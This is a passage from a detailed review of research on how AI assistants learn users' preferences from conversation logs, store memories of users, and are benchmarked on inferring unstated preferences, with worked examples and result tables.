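| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best MTBench score in three of the four cases and the worst WildBench score in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that users state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that learning to guess unstated wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

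This seems plausible given how the training works. The model is given only the original request, but the target answer also satisfies a wish that the user expressed later. If a user asked for a chart and then complained that the y-axis had no label, the model learns to label axes, which helps everyone. But if a user asked for a poem and then wanted it shorter, the model learns to write shorter poems for everyone, including people who don't want them. Liu and colleagues pooled the users, so they can't show whether the same training would have helped the person who complained.

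The answers rewritten in response to users' complaints weren't clearly better than GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to the same requests. Even with the complaint included in its input, a separate reward model scored the rewritten answers higher only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat.

### Linking complaints to a user's history

Jin and colleagues grouped the conversations by user. They had a language model summarise each user's history into a description of their preferences, called a persona, and included it in the prompt when training Llama 3.1 8B. When the user had given feedback, the model rewrote its answer to follow it, and DPO training taught the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. When the user had given none, the model wrote 64 answers, a reward model scored them using the persona, and training taught the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

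The test covered 100 users with at least ten conversations each, and the last five were held back. OpenAI's o3 summarised each user's earlier history and judged whether the new model's answers or ChatGPT's original ones suited the user better. Llama's win rate on personalisation was 38.2% before training. When the model also wrote a description of the user, the rate rose to 62.5% with rewrites and 62.3% with reward scores. The same reward training without individual descriptions reached 54.2%, so only about 8 points of the improvement came from tailoring the training to each user.

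Ten people also compared answers and chose the trained models' over the original Llama's in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. But they were judging logged conversations, so neither they nor o3 could confirm what the original users wanted.

Jin and colleagues also weakened the data's link to real reactions by replacing every answer with one from Llama, which they did to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text. They kept the users' messages, so a complaint about ChatGPT's answer could follow a Llama answer that didn't have the fault.

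They also filtered the rewrites with reward models, which raised the improvement in o3's overall judgement from 2.5 points to 23.4. They say the noise in the logs includes harmful feedback and signals "misaligned with common expectations". Removing these makes sense for a general assistant, but a user's unusual personal taste can look exactly like one of those misaligned signals.

### Rescoring an answer after the user's next message

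*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, introduces a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes when given extra information. Here, that information is the user's next message. The method uses neither the labels nor the rewriting.

1. The model computes the probability of each token in its original answer, given the conversation up to that point.
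2. It computes the probabilities of the same tokens again, with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint about the future.
3. The difference between the two log-probabilities becomes the training signal. If a token has become less likely, training lowers its probability, and if it has become more likely, training raises it.

If x is the conversation, y the answer and o the user's next message, the signal for token i is

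Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and she objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after her objection | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
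| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

Given her objection, the comma after YES becomes very unlikely, because a one-word answer would have ended there. The probability of "Water" hardly changes, because some explanation is almost certain to follow a comma. The training therefore penalises the comma, where the answer went wrong, and leaves YES alone. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have penalised YES too, even though it was correct.

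If the next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities should barely change. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 times 4 is, and the signal stays close to zero throughout. The model therefore ignores many changes of topic without a separate program to classify them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. With the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it scored 50.7 and 84.5, and did slightly worse than before training on a set of hard mathematics and coding questions. The gains are modest, but the method extracts something useful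 even from unfiltered logs. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

The paper also connects the signal to what the user wants. If users choose their next message according to how much they value it, and the model updates its predictions exactly by Bayes' rule, the expected signal for a whole answer is r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r is the answer's value to the user and Z is a normalising term. But Z also depends on the answer, so even under these assumptions the answer with the highest signal isn't necessarily the one the user values most.

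### The individual users in this work were simulated

The results for individual users are much more impressive, but they come from simulated interactions rather than logs. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for a beginner, and responded to every summary that Qwen3-4B wrote. The adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. It did as well as or better than the original model did with the user's preferences in its prompt. When the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to them.

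Another test introduced three compatible preferences, such as a dislike of emojis, one after another, with 500 interactions for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the user, and the model being trained retained the earlier preferences as it learned new ones. This shows that the method can build up knowledge of a user in a model's weights and revise it. In both tests, though, the model that simulated the user also judged the results.

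These simulated users also gave far more informative feedback than real people do. They were instructed to comment briefly on how the answer fit their hidden preferences, and on nothing else. In WildChat, only 17% to 36% of follow-ups contain negative feedback or a renewed attempt with feedback, so collecting 50 such reactions would take roughly 140 to 290 follow-up messages. Many of those reactions would concern mistakes or one-time wishes.

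### Averaging what a user keeps asking for

A single complaint reflects both the user's general preferences and the needs of the moment, but the needs of the moment may cancel out over many conversations. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, call this the implicit-preference hypothesis. They assume that a user's interventions improve the next answer for her on average, though not every time, and that the resulting changes have something in common that will also suit her future requests.

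UPSHIFT looks for this common part in a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. For each conversation, it subtracts the representation of the first answer from that of an answer given after the user intervened. It averages these differences over all her conversations, then adds a small multiple of the average to the model's representations when the model answers a new request. The model's weights don't change, and her history doesn't have to be in the prompt.

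Suppose the representation had only two numbers, one for length and one for topic. Three conversations might produce the changes (−2, +3), (−1, −4) and (−3, +1). Their average is (−2, 0), so the shifts in topic cancel out and a preference for shorter answers remains. But if the user shortens her emails and lengthens her reports, those changes cancel out too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector can't represent preferences that depend on the task.

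Their data also come from simulation. They based 40 simulated users on public LinkedIn profiles, which describe people's careers but not what kind of answers they prefer. Each user had 60 four-round conversations with Qwen3-8B and another 60 with Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which could see the profile, then judged answers on ten new topics. The best version averaged every difference between the first and last answers. It raised the Elo rating, a score based on pairwise wins, from 1364 to 1605 with the smaller model and from 1342 to 1592 with the larger. The smaller model's 241-point gain corresponds to winning about 80% of the time.

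Wang and colleagues also gave five of the users vectors computed from other people's conversations. A user's own vector beat these by 32 to 72 points with the smaller model and by 37 to 105 with the larger. By the same formula, a 72-point lead means winning only about 60% of the time. The ratings come from different sets of comparisons, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the 241-point improvement probably comes from changes that nearly any user would welcome. Subtracting a user's vector instead of adding it scored about 240 points worse with the smaller model, but that would also happen with a vector that improves answers for everyone.

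On PrefEval, a benchmark in which the user states a preference near the start of a long conversation, UPSHIFT raised the share of answers that followed the preference from 68.8% to 76.4%. This shows that a vector can help a model follow a stated preference. UPSHIFT has not yet been tested on logs of real people, whose interventions are less regular.

### Whose reactions reach the log

Most satisfied users say nothing. Suppose 70 of 100 answers satisfy the user, who expresses thanks for 2% of them and complains about half of the other 30. The log then contains 15 complaints and one or two thank-yous, so about 90% of the reactions are negative even though most answers were fine. Logs also don't show preferences that the assistant already meets. If a user likes bullet points and always gets them, her user model won't include that preference, and an update that makes the assistant write paragraphs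 would take away a format she likes.

The logs also contain few long histories of individual users. Jin and colleagues trained on 1,268 users who contributed only a few interactions each, and users needed only ten conversations to qualify for the test. With roughly equal amounts of data, training on these users gave better results than training on ten users with long histories. Peng and colleagues also found that data from more users made a better reward model. A shared model benefits from this variety, but these results don't show how much a system could learn about one person over several years.

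The categories also don't separate corrections of errors from personal preferences. In both "The date should be 1994, not 1995" and "use a list, not a table", the user points out a fault and says how to fix it, but only the second belongs in a user model. The gains from pooled logs probably come mostly from complaints like the first, because the benchmarks reward qualities that almost everyone wants.

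Researchers could use logs with long histories to test whether a system has learned one person's tastes. Peng and colleagues had their reward model predict whether users reacted positively or negatively to 948 responses it hadn't trained on, and it did better than conventional reward models. The same test could compare predictions made with and without a user's history. It would check them against the user's actual next message, whereas Jin and colleagues relied on o3's opinion of what the user would like.

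## How assistants store and use a memory of the user

To use someone's history in a later session, an assistant needs a memory system that decides what to keep and when to retrieve it. Most of these systems follow the same five steps, any of which can turn a correct observation into a wrong one.

### One remark on its way into a prompt

Suppose a user asks in March, "Can you cut this email to three lines? My manager only reads the top."

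1. The system extracts a note. A language model reads the conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping. A good note would be "emails to her manager should be short". "Prefers short emails" is just as easy to write, but it leaves out the manager.
2. It consolidates the note with others. If the memory already contains "likes bullet points in summaries", the two may merge into "prefers concise, structured writing". She never asked for that in general.
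3. It resolves conflicts. In May she asks for a long email to a client, and the system has to delete the old note, keep it or add a condition. If the note still mentioned the manager, there would be no conflict. When the manager leaves in June, nothing she writes contradicts the note, so nothing prompts the system to change it.
4. It retrieves notes for a new request. In July she wants to email her landlord about a leaking roof. The note about writing style matches the word "email". A note that she keeps a dated record of every repair may not match, although it would be more useful.
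5. It inserts the notes into the prompt. The model reads "the user prefers concise, structured writing", with no sign that this was a guess, and writes three lines without any dates.

If each of the five steps handled 90% of remarks correctly, and the errors were independent, all five would handle only 59% of remarks correctly. One mistake can also lead to another. If a user complains that an email to her landlord was too short, the system may note that she now prefers long emails and make her next email to a manager too long.

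Keeping her sentence from March would have prevented this, because it names the manager and gives the reason. A system that kept only "prefers concise, structured writing" can't recover either.

### Entries, graphs and linked notes

Research systems differ mainly in what they store and what they do with it when something changes. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own design with three well-known ones from 2025.

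Mem0 keeps a list of entries. For each new piece of information, it adds an entry, updates or deletes an existing one, or leaves the list unchanged. If the user gets a new manager who wants full details, an update replaces the old note. This keeps the list short, but the earlier wording is lost even if the update was a mistake. Only the original conversation, if the operator kept it, could then show what the user wrote.

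Zep stores a graph in which people and things are points and facts are the connections between them. It records when each fact was true. For example, "Her manager reads only the top of an email" might be true from March to June and then be replaced by a new fact, but Zep would keep the old one to answer questions about the spring. Zep also keeps the original messages and links the facts to them.

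A-MEM borrows from the Zettelkasten, a card index in which the cards refer to one another. It records each experience as a structured note, links it to related notes, and may revise older notes when a new one arrives. Revisions keep a note's original text but change the description stored with it, which can affect which requests retrieve the note.

### Working out what matters for the request at hand

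QUMem, from August 2026, changes how the system divides up a history and how it searches the resulting pieces. A small classifier checks whether each user message continues the same task as the previous one. This groups the conversation into episodes, so that a decision stays together with its reasons and outcome.

A language model then extracts three kinds of memory from each episode: facts, preferences and "insights". In the paper's example, "the user joined a swimming club" is a fact, and her liking for swimming classes with a supportive environment is a preference. The insight is that she tends to choose low-pressure places to exercise, and it might apply to other activities. QUMem stores each item separately, so if a programmer mentions in one conversation that she likes concise code and that her current project must work with Python 3.9, her preference for concise code can carry over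 to her next project without the Python requirement.

Each memory also links to the messages that support it and records the position of the latest one. These links matter most for the insights, which go furthest beyond what the user said. Anyone who doubts the insight about exercise can follow its links to the conversation about swimming.

When a new request arrives, QUMem doesn't simply search for similar text. It runs three steps, each of which uses a language model.

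1. The first works out what the system needs to know about the user for this request, including whether a relevant preference may have changed.
2. The second turns those needs into search queries and chooses which kinds of memory to search.
3. The third reads the results together and writes a description of the user's current state, which goes to the model along with the request.

For the landlord's email, the assistant might ask in the first step how she writes to people she needs something from. In the third step, it could then set aside the note about her manager, but only if the note still mentioned him.

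The table shows how the four systems did on PersonaMem, a test in which a model picks the best of four responses for a simulated user. The scores are percentages of correct answers with GPT-4o-mini, and guessing would score 25. The last column gives the average number of tokens each system used per message in the history to build its memory.

| System | All questions | Latest preference | How a preference evolved | Applying it to a new situation | Tokens per message |
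|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 42.4 | 47.7 | 44.7 | 26.0 | 3,318 |
| Zep | 43.3 | 44.0 | 50.8 | 29.0 | 13,337 |
| Mem0 | 53.0 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 42.5 | 6,402 |
| QUMem | 61.0 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 | 1,221 |

Zep had the lowest score on the latest preference and only matched Mem0 on how a preference had evolved, even though the dates it stores should help most with preferences that change. The test can't separate the effect of Zep's graph from the effect of how Zep searches it, so either could be responsible. Wang and colleagues also ran their competitors' systems themselves, and another team might have got better results from them.

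Most of QUMem's lead seems to come from the three steps it uses to read its memories at the time of the request. Without them, its accuracy fell to 54.5%, close to Mem0's, while removing the division into episodes reduced it only to 58.4%. The token count doesn't include those three steps, which every personalised response requires.

Acting on a preference is also harder than choosing the right response. On KnowU-Bench, where an agent has to use a person's past behaviour to decide what to do on a phone, QUMem completed 17.4% of the tasks and Mem0 12.8%. Neither experiment measured whether the links to supporting messages help anyone catch a wrong memory, the main reason to keep those links.

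### Memory without text

In September 2026, Ke, Chen and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. Their system, LGM, represents a user's history as numbers.

LGM runs each past interaction through a language model and condenses the model's internal activity into a list of 32 numbers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, describes each list using a few of 256 "concepts". LGM converts each new request the same way and gives more weight to past interactions that share concepts with it. It then passes information between the request and those interactions four times and compresses the result into 16 artificial tokens, which it places in front of the request.

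This can connect remarks that have no words in common. In one example from the paper, a user has only mentioned that a salad fits her dietary needs and the other options don't. When she later asks for an indulgent dessert, three systems that search text choose something with dairy, while LGM chooses the one dairy-free option. That option is a salad, so the example tests whether a system respects her dietary needs more than whether it finds the dessert she asked for.

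On a set of questions about preferences that users never stated, with histories of 32,000 tokens, LGM scored 62.9%. The readable 2,000-token memory of Jiang and colleagues, which used the same small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 55.2%. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6%, but that comparison is less fair because Ke and colleagues trained LGM for this kind of task and took GPT-5-Chat's score from the benchmark's own paper.

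The model learns to ignore the 16 tokens if they don't carry information. Training therefore also requires it to write out the supporting evidence from those tokens alone, and removing this requirement hurt accuracy more than removing any other part the researchers tested. A developer might also be able to read this written-out evidence to see what a response was based on. But the model reconstructs it from a compressed version and could get it wrong, so the developer would still need the original conversations to check a memory properly.

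### ChatGPT's path from saved notes to a background summary

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask the assistant to remember something or let it pick up details itself, such as a preference for meeting notes with action items at the bottom. OpenAI also tried to steer it away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked.

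Saving these memories depended on strong cues, and the memories went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published with the 2026 version, gives the example of an explicit instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The company compares the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats, at first for paying users. Free users got a lighter version on 3 June. The feature was on by default, except for people who had already opted out of memory. It relied on a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which goes through a user's chats and compiles memories without being asked. From then on, ChatGPT inferred much of what it kept about a person.

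Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported the release of the current version of ChatGPT's memory on 4 June 2026. It replaces the list of separate facts with a prose profile that has categories such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The background process also revises the profile over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This handles facts with a known end date, but it wouldn't help with the departed manager unless the user mentioned that he had left.

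By October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* listed past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may omit details. A Sources panel under a response can show a chat or email that contributed to it, though not necessarily everything that did. The panel is still an improvement, because a user whose email came out too short might be able to open the past conversation that led to this. Depending on the source, she can also mark it as not relevant.

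Anthropic released its own feature called dreaming about four weeks before OpenAI's 2026 version. According to the blog of Glasp, a software vendor, Anthropic's feature writes its conclusions to files that people can read and audit, while OpenAI's users see only a summary.

Automatic memory makes the kinds of mistake one would expect from the first of the five steps. *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute that relays a report by the magazine t3n, describes two. ChatGPT may record a user who spent a week looking up repair guides as a handyman, and one who searched for places near a holiday destination as living there.

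### Gemini's use of email, photos and past chats

By November 2024, Google's assistant, Gemini, could store information that users chose to save, and in February 2025 it began using past chats, according to Gaertner's history of these products, *A Durable Synthesis of You* (2026). The larger change came on 14 January 2026 with Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. It started as a test version for paying subscribers in the United States. By March, it was free for all users there, according to Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026).

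Unlike a conversation, most of this evidence was never meant for an assistant. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google vice president Woodward (2026) describes standing in a tyre shop and asking Gemini for his minivan's tyre size. Gemini also suggested all-weather tyres, based on photos of family road trips to Oklahoma. Woodward warns that such inferences can be wrong. From hundreds of photos taken at a golf course, Gemini might infer that a man loves golf, when he is only there because he loves his son. He can correct this by telling Gemini that he doesn't like golf, but only if he notices the mistake.

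Retrieval matters even more for Gemini than for ChatGPT, because a person's emails and photos often exceed the million tokens that Gemini can take in at once. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that Google's solution, context packing, finds and uses only the information that a request needs. The selected information can then dominate the response. MediaPost reports that Google's technical paper calls this "tunnel vision", and gives the example of a user who loves coffee shops and asks for help planning a trip to Australia.

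Connected apps are off until the user turns them on. After that, Personal Intelligence is on in every new chat, but the user can switch it off for a single conversation, according to Google's help page, published by March 2026. A separate setting controls the use of past Gemini chats. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* found this setting on by default even for people who had declined to connect their apps.

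| Feature | Stated by the user | Inferred | Default | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory (October 2026) | Custom instructions, requests to remember something | A summary drawn from past chats and other connected sources | On unless the user opts out; the new version is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | A partial summary and some of the sources behind a response |
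| Gemini, past chats (2026) | Instructions for Gemini, corrections | Likes, dislikes and preferences | On | The chats themselves |
| Gemini, connected apps (March 2026) | Corrections, such as "I don't like golf" | Interests, relationships and facts about people close to the user | Off, then on in every new chat once enabled | Sources that Gemini names or explains, which it tries to do but doesn't always manage |

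On 26 March 2026, Google also introduced a way to bring memories from other assistants into Gemini. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, presents it as a way to avoid starting over. The user pastes a prompt into the old assistant and copies the resulting summary into Gemini. Gaertner points out that the text in Google's demonstration describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories, although that person did not write it.

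If ChatGPT had wrongly concluded that the user prefers concise writing, the import would give Gemini that conclusion as a plain statement about her, without the conversation that could disprove it. Users can also import their full chat history, which would include that conversation. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, neither import was available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom as of April 2026.

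### What the companies have measured

Help pages and announcements describe what a feature is meant to do, so they are good evidence about settings and defaults but not about how often the assistant is right about a user. OpenAI has published some measurements, which The Decoder and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reported in June 2026. The table shows success rates (%) in the company's own tests of the memory it offers paying users.

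| Test | Saved memories (2024) | With past chats (2025) | Background summary (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a relevant fact | 41.5 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| Follows a preference | 31.4 | 55.3 | 71.3 |
| Takes the passage of time into account | – | 52.2 | 75.1 |

The improvement is large, and most users would probably notice it, but the newest version still fails to follow a preference in more than a quarter of the tests. These tests may also be easier than ordinary use. In OpenAI's main example, a user who has mentioned being vegetarian later asks for meal ideas. In its example of an "implicit preference", a user mentions living near San Francisco, and ChatGPT should suggest local options. In both cases the user has stated the fact, and the assistant only has to recognize that it matters. It doesn't have to infer a taste from how someone edits drafts or reacts to them.

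In its description of the tests, OpenAI also doesn't say how many prompts it used or how it decided which responses were correct. Google admits in its announcement to inaccurate responses and "over-personalization", and asks users to report them with a thumbs-down, but gives no error rate there.

None of these figures measures what share of inferred memories users would call true. Recall tests can't measure this, because a memory passes if the assistant uses it at the right moment. If ChatGPT had stored "prefers short emails" for the woman with the impatient manager, it could recall that note every time she emailed anyone and still be wrong about her.

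## Benchmarks of preference inference from long histories

The first personalisation benchmarks didn't test whether a model could infer unstated preferences. LaMP, from 2024, tested whether a model could do small tasks, such as tagging films or writing headlines, the way a particular person had done them before. LongMemEval tested recall over many sessions, mostly of facts the user had explicitly stated. PrefEval and PersonaMem then tested whether a model's advice fits what the user likes, but PrefEval's preferences never change and PersonaMem's users mostly state theirs directly. Jiang and colleagues released PersonaMem-v2 in December 2025 to test preferences that change and that users reveal only in passing.

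### Preferences revealed in passing

GPT-5 invented the 1,000 users of PersonaMem-v2, giving them jobs, families, health problems and a total of more than 20,000 preferences. It then wrote a short conversation to reveal each preference, usually while the user was asking for help with something else. For example, a user might want help translating a message in which she turns down a friend's invitation because loud restaurants give her headaches. PersonaMem-v2 joins each user's conversations into a history of 32,000 tokens, and a longer version adds unrelated conversations about mathematics and code to reach 128,000 tokens.

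At the end of the history, the user makes a new request, such as where to take her parents for dinner, and the model picks one of four answers. All four are reasonable, but only one suits this user. GPT-5 also discarded any question that a model could answer without the history, which left only about 30%. The final test has 5,000 questions.

OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat picked the right answer 45.6% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%. If the model inferred a share k of the preferences and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 45.6% would mean it inferred only about 27% of them. GPT-5-Chat is a 2025 model, and newer models may do better.

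The table shows the average accuracy of all the OpenAI models in the test, by type of preference.

| Type of preference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of people like the user | 48.9 |
| Neutral | 41.6 |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0 |
| Stayed the same | 40.1 |
| Changed during the history | 35.4 |
| The user's own | 42.1 |
| Somebody else's, which the model must not attribute to the user | 17.5 |

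The last figure is the most worrying. If a user pastes in a message from a brother who loves camping, a model that mistakes his preference for hers will plan camping trips for her. The models did worse than random guessing among four options, which suggests that the other person's preference misled them. But this figure varied by nearly 12 points in either direction, so it is only a rough estimate.

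Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 did not significantly improve the models' performance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble interpreting the hints than finding them in a long text. The two best models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, are both strong at reasoning, which supports this view. But the removed text was all mathematics and code, which a model can probably ignore easily when a user asks about an unrelated subject such as dinner.

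### Users who don't fit the stereotype

The researchers showed each preference on its own to a model and had it guess what kind of person would hold it. The preference counted as stereotypical if the guess resembled the actual user, and anti-stereotypical if the guess was the opposite of the user. The 16-point difference between the two shows that models answer partly from what they have learned about people in general. Grundy, a 1979 system that recommended novels, was explicitly designed to use stereotypes in this way.

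Relying on a stereotype is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 80% of people with a user's background like quiet holidays and the rest like adventurous holidays. The user then makes a remark that is three times as likely to come from someone who likes adventurous holidays. The odds that she likes them rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so a quiet holiday is still the better guess. A second, independent remark of the same strength raises the odds to 9:4, and the assistant should then suggest an adventurous holiday.

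PersonaMem-v2 turns each preference into one conversation of two to six turns, so the models sometimes had little evidence against the stereotype, and the result doesn't show that they gave stereotypes too much weight. It does show that users with unusual tastes benefit least, because they depend on the assistant noticing what they wrote. An assistant that ignores a user's history can still make decent suggestions if her tastes are typical.

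### Training a model to keep notes

Jiang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to keep a readable memory of the user. It works as follows.

1. The model reads the first chunk of the history, up to 5,000 tokens, and writes a note about the user of at most 2,048 tokens.
2. It reads the next chunk together with its note, and rewrites the note. It can't go back to earlier chunks, so anything it leaves out is gone.
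3. After the last chunk, the user's request arrives, and the model answers it from the note alone.

After reading the i-th chunk of the history, Cᵢ, the model f updates its note to Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁). After T chunks, it answers the request q with f(M_T, q). The model doesn't see the request while it writes the notes, so it has to predict what will matter. One note recorded that a user likes spring walks by a river but avoids grassy areas because of her mild pollen allergy.

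The training is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. The model goes through each history eight times, producing a sequence of notes and an answer each time. If three answers are right and each earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.375. Training makes the three sequences above this average more likely and the five below it less likely. Every note in a sequence gets the same reward, based on the final answer, so a good early note gets no credit if a later rewrite drops a line needed for the answer.

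The trained note-keeping model scored 55.2% on the four-option questions, slightly above the 53.8% scored by a Qwen3-4B trained to read the full history. When models had to write their own answers, the note-keeping model scored 60.7% and GPT-5-Chat scored 46.2%. The notes save computation only after the model has read the whole history once to write them.

The trained models' higher scores show that the histories contain clues GPT-5-Chat failed to use, but they don't show that a small model understands people better than GPT-5-Chat does. Qwen3-4B trained on 18,000 questions from the same process that produced the test, and GPT-5-Chat did not. The training users were different from the test users, so Qwen3-4B can't have memorised the answers, but it could still have learned how GPT-5 tends to hide a preference in an email. Three copies of GPT-5-Chat also judged the written answers in both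 training and the test, so Qwen3-4B could have learned which answers this judge scores highly.

### Right answers without knowing the user

A model can sometimes pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without learning anything about the user. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, checked for this in their benchmark, RealPref, which has 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still got 56.3% right when they gave it the four options without any history.

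This is probably because many preferences are dislikes. If a user hates crowds, the three wrong options may all be crowded places, so the quiet one stands out. When the researchers instead showed one option at a time and had the model judge whether it suited the user, accuracy without the history fell to 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. PersonaMem-v2's filter should remove many such giveaways, but a four-option score means little unless researchers also report the model's accuracy without the history.

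The possible answers in *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) differ in whether they complete the task, fit the user's preferences and sound confident, which gives eight combinations. A model that rejects every incomplete or hesitant answer has two left, so it could get about half the questions right by guessing between them, without knowing the user. The benchmark includes questions asked before the user has revealed any relevant preference, which provide a baseline for this guessing.

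When a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options, the options can't give the answer away, but the answer then has to be graded. In RealPref, Claude Sonnet 4 scores each answer from 1 to 5. On 100 answers, its scores correlated at 0.88 with those of graduate students contributing to the project, which suggests that it applies the scoring rules much as people would.

The scoring rules are harder to defend. One of the three scales gives an answer the lowest score if it doesn't mention or reflect the user's preference, and the highest if it focuses on the preference throughout. Suppose the woman who gets headaches in loud restaurants asks for a place to eat and receives the address of a quiet one, with no mention of her headaches. Most people would be happy with that answer, but it might score poorly for awareness of her preference, while an assistant that brings up her headaches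 in every answer would score well.

### Fainter hints and longer histories

RealPref expresses each preference in four ways. The user states it directly, mentions it during a conversation about something else, implies it through a metaphor or rhetorical question, or reveals it through her reactions to experiences over several sessions. Models scored lower as the expression became less direct. The hints were clear enough for people, who correctly answered 98% of the questions about implied preferences and 96% of those about reactions when they saw only the relevant conversations.

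The decline was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which also performed best. Guo and colleagues suggest that the other models hardly used preferences in their answers, so it made little difference how the user had expressed them.

Unlike on PersonaMem-v2, scores on RealPref also fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They fell further when the same amount of unrelated conversation came between the hints and the request. RealPref's extra conversations include small talk and everyday questions, which may be harder for a model to separate from personal remarks than mathematics and code are. RealPref also starts with a much shorter history, so it can detect losses that occur before a history reaches 32,000 tokens.

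Part of the problem seems to be that models don't look for preferences unless prompted. At 142,000 tokens, adding one sentence telling the model to recall the user's preferences helped the two GPT-5 models about as much as retrieving relevant passages did, but at 247,000 tokens retrieval worked better. A developer can add such a sentence to every prompt, although it could lead the assistant to bring up irrelevant preferences.

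Some hints appear only in photos or audio. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on 20 invented users who send photos and voice messages as well as text. One user may never mention a cat, but pet supplies appear at the edge of her selfies and a cat meows in the background of her voice messages. Most of the systems tested first convert pictures and sounds into written captions.

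With the whole captioned history in its prompt, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 76.9% of questions correctly when the evidence was explicit and 38.3% when it was in the background. Without any history, it scored 30.0% and 25.7% respectively, so the background clues helped a little. More detailed captions captured more of these clues but used far more tokens. Models that received the images and sounds directly didn't consistently do better.

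Poor captions probably don't fully explain the models' trouble with background clues. People who read a text version of the full history scored 82.8% on these clues, about the same as on the explicit ones. If they read the same captions as the models, the captions contained most of the clues and the models failed to connect them. A single meow could come from a neighbour's cat, so meowing is a useful clue only when it recurs.

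### From one kind of task to another

A user model would be much more useful if the assistant could apply what it learned in one kind of task to another. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests this with assistants that act through other software. For example, a user might say only "book a flight for my trip", leaving the assistant to fill in the travel class. She has never booked a flight through the assistant, but she has chosen a cheap restaurant, a free tourist attraction and a compact car, so a good assistant should infer that she wants economy class.

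The MPT benchmark has 4,695 requests that leave out a detail the assistant needs. In some, the missing detail appears several times in the user's history, so the assistant can copy it. In others, it appears only once, and the assistant needs to look for support elsewhere. In the hardest, it never appears, and the assistant has to infer it from different kinds of choices.

Yoon and colleagues also introduce a method, PRefine, that tries to state the preference behind a user's actions instead of storing the actions.

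1. After each session, a language model proposes a description of the user's preference, based on its previous description and what the user just did.
2. A second step checks the description against the whole history so far. It must have enough evidence, apply beyond a single action, be specific enough to guide a choice and agree with recent behaviour.
3. If the description fails, the model revises it using the checker's comments, up to five times.
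4. When a new request arrives, the description goes into the prompt, where it takes up only about 26 tokens.

The table shows F1 scores, averaged over five models, for requests that leave out every relevant detail. The scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missing and wrong details.

| Method | Detail appears repeatedly | Appears once | Never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
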